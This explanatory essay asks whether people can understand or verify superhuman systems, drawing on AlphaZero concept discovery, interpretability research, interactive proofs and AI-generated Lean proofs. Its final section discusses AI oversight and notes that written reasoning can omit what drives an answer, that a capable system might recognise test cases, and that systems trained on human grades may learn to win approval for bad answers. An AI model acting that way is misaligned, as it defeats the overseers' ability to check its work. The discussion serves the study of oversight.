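| Read every entry | n | 86,400 items | 86.4 trillion items |
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 416 items | about 13 million items |
| Try every guest list | 2ⁿ | 16 items | 46 items |

Discoveries can depend on comparing pairs of findings, as Swanson's discovery about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome did. Someone who compared one pair a second could check every pair among 416 findings in a day, while the faster mind could do the same for 13 million. It might find connections that no group of people would ever have time to look for, although a person could understand each one once it was pointed out. So even if Deutsch is right that minds differ only in speed and memory, they could still differ enormously in what they discover.

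The figure of 30 extra guests assumes that both minds try every list. If each condition involves only two people, such as "if Ann comes, Ben must come", the host can work much faster by following the consequences from one person to the next and checking for a contradiction. Computer scientists know of no comparably fast method that always works when conditions involve three people. Most doubt that one exists, but they have not proved that none does. For some other tasks, such as working out who can force a win in chess on larger and larger boards, they have proved that no method avoids explosive growth in the number of steps. Even then, a mind may find a good move without proving that it is the best one.

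A more capable mind may therefore gain more from a better method than from greater speed. In encryption, for example, each extra binary digit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so 30 more digits cancel out a billionfold gain in speed. A longer key protects against an eavesdropper who can only try keys one by one, but not against one who finds a flaw in the code or persuades someone to hand over the key.

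### More properties than descriptions

Even a mind with unlimited time might lack a description for some of what exists. English allows infinitely many descriptions, but each is a finite string of symbols, so one could arrange them in a numbered list, shortest first. A method devised by the mathematician Georg Cantor shows why no such list can cover every property of the whole numbers.

Suppose the first three descriptions on the list are "even", "prime" and "greater than 10". We can define a new property that the number n has exactly when the nth description doesn't fit it. The number 1 has the new property because it is not even. The number 2 doesn't have it, because 2 is prime. The number 3 has it because 3 is not greater than 10. The new property differs from the nth description at the number n, so it differs from every description on the list.

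The instructions just given are a finite description of the missing property, but only in a richer language than the one used for the list. They depend on knowing which property each description on the list picks out, and a precise language cannot express that about all of its own descriptions without contradiction. The richer language will also have properties it cannot describe, much as each stronger system of arithmetic has a new truth it cannot prove.

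*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of argument to ask whether language models represent things for which people have no concept. It treats a property as any set of a model's internal states. If there are infinitely many possible states, there are more properties than finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description. This limit would apply to any mind that had to store or share its ideas as finite strings, so it doesn't separate people from a more capable mind of that kind.

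The counting argument also doesn't show that anything important is missing. It counts every set as a property, including sets with no pattern. Suppose someone tossed a coin for each of the infinitely many whole numbers and collected the numbers that came up heads. The collection would almost certainly have no finite description, but a mathematician would miss nothing of interest by not knowing about it. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of the properties they count need not be significant for the model, and that only experiments can show which ones it uses. An important property could still lack a description, but the counting argument gives no reason to expect this.

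Real computers also have a finite number of states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and each can be described by listing the states that have it, but most have no description much shorter than that list. For 100 states, the list takes 100 binary digits, one for each state. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 90 digits, so they cover fewer than one in a thousand of the 2¹⁰⁰ properties. A mind with more memory could use longer descriptions and so work with properties that people could not hold in their heads. This would be an advantage in capacity, and people could still write the descriptions down.

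## Whether people can learn what superhuman systems know

Computer programs now play chess and Go far better than any person, so researchers can use these games to test whether people can learn from a system that surpasses them.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways an intellect could greatly exceed ours. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom estimates that one running ten thousand times as fast as a brain could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A person with enough time could follow the thesis. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter in a way that speed does not explain. The gap between people and other animals is of this kind, since a dog whose brain ran ten thousand times faster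 would still not discover that seven is prime.

Some ideas fall between these, in that people would not have had them but can follow them. Pierucci and colleagues mention research on an "alien space of science", meaning lines of research that make sense but no existing community of scientists is likely to come up with. Once someone states such an idea, scientists can test it and build on it as usual.

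How people could catch up depends on which of these differences they face. More time makes up for slower thinking, and a teacher can supply a missing idea, but neither helps someone who cannot form the concept at all. Deutsch thinks people will never face a concept they cannot form, while McGinn thinks they already do in trying to understand consciousness.

### Looking for unfamiliar ideas in AlphaZero

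Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Its neural network estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, and a search then explores how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between the network's internal activity and the concepts human players use, so a good deal of what it learned is familiar to them.

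In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people don't yet have. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a set of weights on the network's artificial neurons. To find these weights, they compared the line of moves that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it rejected. Suppose a network has three neurons, whose activity is (2, 5, 1) for a position in the chosen line and (4, 1, 1) for one in a rejected line. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the first position a score of 5 and the second a score of 1, so they may represent something that the chosen line achieves. The researchers looked for weights that scored the chosen line higher at every step, with as many weights as possible set to zero. Where a line seemed to work by avoiding something, they looked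 for weights that scored it lower instead.

They wanted ideas AlphaZero had learned late in its training, so they started from positions where two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61 percent of the points in a match.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned much more from these positions than from random ones from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

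The last filter tested for novelty. In one late layer of the network, activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's own games and 7,857 for games between human grandmasters. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2 percent of all candidates passed both filters.

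The researchers kept only concepts that another network could learn, so their results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games, not with human knowledge, so an idea that grandmasters know about but usually reject could count as new.

### Teaching four chess champions

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player first tried to find the best continuation in a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and each player had a different set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

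| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth only slightly. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With scores up on eight concepts and down on two, the usual formula gives at least 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors above zero. This is still reasonable evidence that the improvement was more than luck, but it is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

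The reason the scores rose is less clear. The players may have benefited from practice, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also consider whether the players just learned to look for strange moves, although they think experienced champions do this anyway. To rule out such explanations for the student network, they also trained it on random positions, but they describe no similar comparison for the champions. A second group of players could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for other concepts before taking the same final test. If that group had improved just as much, the improvement would not have required learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

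The puzzles also give some idea of what the champions might have understood. In one of them, the champion moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero's bishop first goes further up the board, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to the square the champion chose. This seemingly pointless detour weakens the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White is better after this exchange, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

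Someone who follows this can explain why the detour matters and what would have happened without it, which is comprehension in the sense used here. The champion went from solving none of four puzzles based on the same concept to solving two of four, but Schut and colleagues admit that it is not clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They loosely describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but warn that this description may not capture it fully. People may therefore be able to understand each example, and even solve new ones, without understanding what unites them.

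### Human Go after superhuman programs

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The 37th move of the second game astonished him and the commentators. Schut and colleagues treat it as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people lacked. Professional players soon gained access to similar programs and began studying with them.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim, Bas van Opheusden and Thomas Griffiths examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human play had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared.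 Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and such moves became more closely associated with good play.

This is much more evidence than four champions can provide, and it comes from real games. But it is weaker evidence of understanding, because a professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. New moves don't prove understanding either, since a move copied from a program also counts as new the first time a person plays it. A better test would be how well players do when an opponent departs from the line they have studied, because those who only memorised the moves should do worse than those who know what each move was for. The players in the chess experiment did face positions they had not studied.

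Go players learned some of what the programs had discovered and may have come to understand the programs better, but the programs still beat them.

### Distinctions that no human concept fits

Anyone who knows the rules of chess can describe AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre. But language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, might use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Pierucci and colleagues consider this possibility in their September 2026 paper, which also contains the argument that there are more properties than descriptions. They call such distinctions xeno-representations.

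People can understand an unfamiliar concept if they can build it from ones they already have, as anyone who understands "woman" and "fish" can understand "mermaid". Pierucci and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a single feature of a model responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that has to be revised" roughly covers all of these, but the model might group them by something more precise that people cannot name.

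They propose three conditions for identifying a xeno-representation:

1. Researchers can reliably find the same internal pattern in a range of contexts.
2. Changing the pattern changes what the model does.
3. Attempts to say what the pattern means remain weak or keep changing, although the pattern itself is stable.

Researchers can test the second condition without interpreting anything. They strengthen the pattern while the model is running, or replace it with a neutral one, and see whether the output changes. In symbols, they look for

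P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the strength of the pattern, z its normal value, δ the amount the researchers add, and Y some measurable feature of the output. "Do" means that they set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also need to confirm the result on fresh data and to try random changes of the same size, because almost any large disturbance will affect the output. The effect can be trivial, such as making it more likely that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter *a*.

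No one has shown that xeno-representations exist. Pierucci and colleagues call whether they exist an empirical question, and all their examples are hypothetical. They argue that the lack of real examples is weak evidence against the idea, because researchers usually choose a human concept, such as truthfulness or refusal, and then look for it inside a model. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, took this approach with a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones, and concluded that the deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations. Their result is consistent with that conclusion, but the deeper layers might instead hold the same human concepts in a form that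 is harder to detect.

Opaque communication between programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a message can be hard to read even when its content is simple. Pierucci and colleagues describe experiments in which programs trained to cooperate invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people struggled to interpret. Outsiders could not read messages in a wartime cipher either, though many of them were weather reports.

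A pattern that met all three conditions for a xeno-representation would not necessarily be a case of cognitive closure, because people might still come to understand it. The third condition depends on people's current concepts and how hard they have tried, and people can form new concepts. Mathematicians had no concept of a complex number until they found a use for one. One of the paper's hypothetical examples, the "echoid", makes distant words share a feature of spelling. Pierucci and colleagues say that people could describe it completely once they discovered it.

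If researchers knew everything that activates a pattern, how it relates to other patterns and what happens when they change it, it is unclear what would be left to understand. Physicists know electric charge in much the same way, by what it does, and few people would say they have no concept of it. Someone who knew a pattern this way could say what would have happened if it had been weaker, so they would have at least some comprehension of it, even if, as Pierucci and colleagues suggest, such knowledge might not amount to a translation into human terms.

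### What a language model can put into words

Hofweber's test for truths beyond us depends on a being that has mastered our language. Language models can at least produce our language fluently, but running the test by asking them would work only if their answers drew on whatever is going on inside them.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues investigated this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of models made by Anthropic. For each word or word fragment a model can produce, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to find patterns that the model could put into words in many contexts, not just one. They called this set of patterns the J-space.

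Anthropic's summary of the study, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes what happened when researchers changed these patterns in the company's model, Claude. When they gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Only a few dozen concepts are active in the J-space at any moment, and it makes up under 10 percent of the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and picked facts out of passages about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

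The other nine-tenths appears to include information that people can easily understand. The researchers also gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, gave Victor Hugo. Yet when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Some part of the model outside the J-space was evidently using the fact that the passage was in Spanish. Similarly, most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how they keep their balance, although a physicist can.

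The study also doesn't show that everything in the J-space can be fully translated into words. Its method looks for patterns linked to words, so it could hardly find any other kind, and it mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary. A word may be the closest label for a pattern without expressing all of it. The collapse of multi-step reasoning still suggests that these models reason largely with patterns close to human words. That may be because they learned from human writing, and a system trained differently might not reason this way.

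These findings complicate Hofweber's test. A model might fail to explain one of its ideas because we lack the concept, or because its answers don't draw on the activity in question. Researchers would have to rule out the second possibility before treating the failure as a sign of a human limit.

### Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI must be incomprehensible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks some such failures are inevitable. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2019), he argues that for certain decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible to people. A large neural network reaches a decision by combining an enormous number of numerical weights. Nobody could understand an explanation that included all of them, and a shorter one would lose accuracy by leaving something out.

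By that standard, no one comprehends a spilled cup of coffee, since no one can track all the molecules. We still understand the spill if we know that a knee jostled the table. Similarly, if a bank's program weighs a thousand facts about an applicant and rejects a loan, the bank may be able to tell the applicant truthfully that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision. That explanation is accurate and useful even though it leaves out the other 999 facts. Yampolskiy's argument rules out complete explanations, which people rarely have of anything, but it doesn't rule out accurate partial ones.

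Some decisions may have no useful partial explanation. If hundreds of facts interact, so that the effect of each depends on the rest, any short account may be misleading. Halford's volunteers had the same problem with only five variables. A system that succeeds in new situations must have found some regularity, because it cannot have memorised the answers, but that regularity might be far too complicated for a person to hold in mind. That would be a capacity limit. How often it arises depends on the system and the task, and Yampolskiy's argument does not show that it arises for most decisions, or for the important ones.

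He also argues that people cannot predict what a more intelligent system will decide, because if they could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This is reasonable for chess moves, since anyone who could always predict AlphaZero's next move could play as well as AlphaZero. It does not extend to outcomes, because a beginner can confidently predict that AlphaZero will beat them. A person could also predict every move by running a copy of the program, without being comparably intelligent.

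The argument about prediction is even weaker evidence about comprehension. The champion could not have predicted the bishop's detour, but a person can follow its purpose once the moves have been played. Explaining a decision afterwards is often easier than making it, so a person could be less intelligent than a system and still understand many of its decisions. But they might understand them too late to act, like a chess player who sees the point of an opponent's sacrifice only after losing the game.

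## Checking the work of a mind one cannot follow

Mathematics gives people their best chance of relying on a mind they cannot follow, because nobody has to accept a proof before checking it, whereas a chess player has to answer a move within minutes. Checking a solution can also be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku obeys the rules, even if they could never have completed it.

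### How a weak checker can trust a strong prover

In the 1980s computer scientists worked out how someone with little computing power could test the claims of someone with a great deal of it, even if the other might be lying. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff called this an interactive proof. A prover makes a claim, and a checker tests it by asking questions that depend on chance.

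A well-known example is the problem of deciding whether two networks of points joined by links are the same, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Six points in a ring and six points in two separate triangles both have six links, with two at each point, but no relabelling turns one into the other. In larger networks the difference can be much harder to find. There are about 2.4 billion billion ways to label 20 points, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 77 years to try them all. Faster methods exist, but no known method is sure to be quick for every pair of very large networks.

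Suppose the prover claims that networks A and B are different, and the checker cannot tell.

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The checker shuffles the labels of the chosen network at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says whether it came from A or B.
4. They repeat this with a new toss and a new shuffle each time.

If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover will be right every time. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of A looks just like a shuffled copy of B, so even a prover with unlimited intelligence can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

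After 20 correct answers, the checker can be almost certain that the networks differ but has no idea how, because each answer only gave the result of a coin toss the checker had already seen. The tosses must also stay secret, because a prover who could see or predict them would pass the test even if the networks were identical.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this general kind of questioning works for every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the problem's size. This holds even if finding the answer would take the checker far too long. A large difference in ability therefore need not prevent checking, but the question must be defined exactly, as the networks are.

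### Proof assistants

Mathematicians usually check machine-made proofs differently, with a program called a proof assistant. In Lean, a widely used one, someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as computer code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks each step and rejects any that does not follow from the axioms and earlier results. People have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust the source of the proof, whether it is a professor or a language model that often makes mistakes.

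Formal proofs are long because they include steps that human readers would fill in for themselves. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human one is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Until recently, volunteers did much of the work of writing formal proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how they use a "blueprint", a map of every statement in a proof and how the statements depend on one another. A software engineer with a few free hours could formalise one statement without following the whole argument.

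### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps needed a fifth colour and considered the smallest of these. They listed arrangements of regions, at least one of which such a map must contain, and then showed that a map containing any of them could not be the smallest, so no map needs a fifth colour.

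Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-color theorem relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether a proof that no mathematician had checked in full was still a proof. Haken said in 1978 that a computer could print the complete proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, but he doubted that anyone wanted to see it.

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, announced in 1998, also relied on long computer calculations and raised the same difficulty. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres can fill more of space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges does, which is π/√18, or about 74 percent. After about four years, the referees said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was correct. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck, which finished checking the whole proof with proof assistants in 2014.

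Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, argues that people still understood why each of these theorems was true, because they had devised the strategy and could explain it. This slightly overstates how well they understood the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians understood why the method would work if every arrangement passed the test, but they couldn't explain why every arrangement did pass, except by saying that the computer had checked them. Still, they knew what the computer was doing and why it mattered.

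### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that nobody at the company had devised. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids such as water and air. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν (its resistance to flowing), the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here f is any outside force, such as stirring. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time.

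The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions and offers a million dollars for a proof of any one. Proving A or B means showing that smooth flows stay smooth forever when there is no outside force. Proving C or D means showing that some smooth starting flow, with some smooth outside force, breaks down. One version in each pair is for infinite space, and the other is for space that repeats like a wallpaper pattern. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. Its result therefore left open whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

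Rearranging the equation shows why the claim is difficult to prove:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − ν∇²u

Anyone can write down a flow whose velocity becomes infinite and define the force as the right-hand side, but that force will normally become infinite too. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. According to OpenAI, the terms on the right become enormous but cancel one another so well that the force f stays smooth.

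The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once for about 88 hours, and that verifying the proof in Lean took another 17. The agents produced a 166-page paper and 616,000 lines of Lean code. When Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said the paper "is not written for humans".

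A proof made with AI's help need not be so opaque. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used AI extensively in almost a year of work on closely related problems. Gamburd reports that Buckmaster explained their main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour on the telephone.

The Lean code also does not match the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that an inequality in the paper's Lemma 8.6 is stronger than its counterpart in the code, so checking the code's version does not establish the paper's. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. By early November mathematicians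 had good reason to believe the theorem but no guarantee that the 166-page paper proves it. This matters for comprehension because the paper is what people would study to learn why the theorem is true.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force, which would answer the question OpenAI's result left open. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate they had not yet released, and no outsider had reported checking it.

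### The results that followed

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of mathematical problems. Klainerman (2026) writes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that many of the claimed results are correct. In late November, in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) still called the release only a potentially large addition to knowledge, because people had to verify and correct each result. Mathematicians had begun holding seminars on some of the results and writing their own explanations.

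On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis, which is the first half of another of Clay's prize problems. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the proof, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

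The largest of these proofs came on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no human yet fully understood the proof, and that the Clay institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. He has said he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

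### Unread and unreadable proofs

A proof that nobody has read may still be short enough for one person to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 60 years gets through about 2.6 billion words. At roughly 500 words a page and ten words a line of code, all of these proofs would fit within that total.

| Text | Length | Words, roughly | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
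| Navier–Stokes paper | 166 pages | 83,000 | under 6 hours |
| Yang–Mills paper | 1,147 pages | 574,000 | 5 days |
| Navier–Stokes code | 616,000 lines | 6.2 million | 51 days |
| Riemann code | 17 million lines | 170 million | almost 4 years |

Nobody understands mathematics at 250 words a minute. A mathematician who needed a day for each page would need five and a half months for the Navier–Stokes paper and just over three years for the Yang–Mills one. Haken's 30,000 pages would take 82 years, so several people would have to divide them up. A reader might follow every line and still not grasp how they fit together, because working memory holds only a few items at once.

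Gamburd describes the Navier–Stokes paper as unread but presumably readable. He expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs before long, with too many cases and interconnections for anyone to understand in a lifetime. He expects this because developers can reward a system whenever its proof passes the checker, whether or not people can follow the proof.

In any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, some theorems have no proof short enough for a person to read. Suppose there were a rule for calculating, for every statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it had one. A computer could then settle whether any statement was provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. So whatever rule we choose, some theorems need longer proofs than it allows, even if it allows 2.6 billion words for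 every symbol in the statement.

This limit applies to every finite mind, though a mind that reads faster would reach it later. It also depends on the axioms, because stronger ones can make some proofs much shorter. It does not imply that any theorem people care about has only unreadable proofs. A long first proof is weak evidence of that, since the author may have missed a shorter one.

People have already made some machine proofs readable. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) describes a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that AI systems solved in early 2026 with a formal proof in Lean. A mathematician then translated the proof into an ordinary written argument. In May an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart, and mathematicians checked, digested and presented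 the result. These proofs were much smaller than the one for the Riemann hypothesis, so they show only that a proof that starts out opaque can become comprehensible.

### What a certificate leaves out

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. A reader who assumed ordinary subtraction would think that Lean had certified something false.

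People had dealt with this problem in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so its wording did not come from the prover. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the reviewers found no unproven assumptions in any of the 175,187 files, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks without finding an error.

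The checking program could also contain a mistake. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the reviewers used several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, in case the original files contained malicious code. These precautions make an error very unlikely. People could take them without following the argument, but had to understand the hypothesis well enough to recognise a correct statement of it.

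A certificate also doesn't explain why the theorem is true. Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, says that people can have every reason to trust a formal proof and still lack an illuminating account of how the result comes about. Proofs by people can have the same shortcoming. Klainerman gives the example of equations that contain a fifth or higher power of the unknown. In the nineteenth century, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve them. Évariste Galois later explained which equations such a formula can solve by studying the symmetries among their solutions. Galois's theory became fundamental throughout mathematics, while mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's original proof.

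### The value of results that nobody understands

Mathematicians can benefit from a theorem before anyone understands its proof. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. As Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out, a proof of the hypothesis establishes all of them. If someone has proved that the hypothesis implies X, and Lean has certified the hypothesis, then X is true, and mathematicians can use it without reading the proof's 17 million lines.

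Moradifam thinks mathematicians may increasingly use verified but partly opaque results as tools, and notes that they already rely on theorems whose full proofs no individual is expected to hold in mind. The proof of one such theorem, the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of symmetry), fills thousands of pages. The comparison is imperfect because mathematicians wrote those pages and each part had an author who could explain it, while no one could yet explain every part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

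In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) would entirely separate proving theorems from understanding them. He proposes a shared AI system for all mathematicians and would measure progress partly by which theorems it can prove with a given amount of computing. Papers would then exist mainly to help people understand. Runge calls this idea speculative, and it would not ensure that anyone had the time or money to write such papers. Klainerman also welcomes help with proofs, which he compares to the calculations that machines already do for natural scientists. But he insists that mathematics is about more than proving theorems.

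The value of a proof that people can check but not follow depends on whether they need the theorem itself or the ideas behind it. Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true would be valuable because many other results depend on it. Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations, and knowing that a specially designed force can make them break down will not help anyone build a better aircraft. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could provide tools for understanding complicated flows, and so lead to better models of turbulence. People would have to understand the proof to gain that insight from it.

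### Oversight without comprehension

The five physicists could responsibly accept a proof that they did not fully understand because they knew exactly what it was supposed to prove, and a reliable program had checked it. Most decisions can't be checked this way. Suppose an AI system recommends new rules for allocating hospital beds, and nobody can follow its reasons. A program could confirm that the rules never assign two patients to one bed, but not that they are good for patients, because nobody has an exact definition of that. Any flaw that the managers didn't think to rule out will get past every formal check.

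In such a case, the managers' failure to understand the plan protects no one, because it keeps them from seeing the flaw but not from carrying out the plan. They also cannot always wait for the results, since patients may die before the flaw shows up in the hospital's records.

The way developers train these systems can make the problem worse. Gamburd points out that mathematics is unusual in that a program can judge success at no cost, whereas in other fields developers have to pay people to grade a system's answers. A system trained on these grades learns to produce answers that the graders approve of, and if they cannot follow the reasons for an answer, they may approve a bad one.

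Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could try to check that text instead. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations described such monitoring as useful but fragile, because the text may leave out something that affects the answer. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude used the concept "spider" without writing the word. An overseer can therefore treat a dangerous plan in the written reasoning as a warning, but the model may still be unsafe if no such plan appears.

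The managers might also borrow an idea from the network example and secretly include cases whose answers they already know. This would expose a careless system, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee of the network test, in which a prover whose claim is false can do no better than guess. A system that does well on the known cases may still fail on the ones that people cannot judge. A capable system might also recognise which cases are tests.

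A second AI system could look for faults in the plan. That helps if the managers can confirm a fault once the system points it out, as people can often understand a chess move that they would never have found. If they cannot follow the criticism either, they have to decide which system to believe, and they cannot tell which is right from how confident each one is.

To maintain human expertise, Park proposes publicly funded offices, independent of AI companies, where mathematicians would examine machine reasoning used in medicine, finance and infrastructure. He would also pay mathematicians to study important machine proofs until they could explain them. These measures would help most where the reasoning has a mathematical form, and Park doesn't suggest that mathematicians could replace doctors or engineers. A mathematician could show the hospital which assumptions its new rules depend on,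 but someone who knows the patients would still have to judge whether those assumptions were true.

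## Whether ignorance protects morality and peace of mind

Several philosophers have argued that people are better off not knowing certain things. Locke thought that much sharper senses would make ordinary life impossible, and Kant thought that proof of God's existence would stop people from acting virtuously. Others have claimed that some truths about the human condition would be unbearable. In each case, the knowledge would harm the people who had it, even if nobody used it as a weapon.

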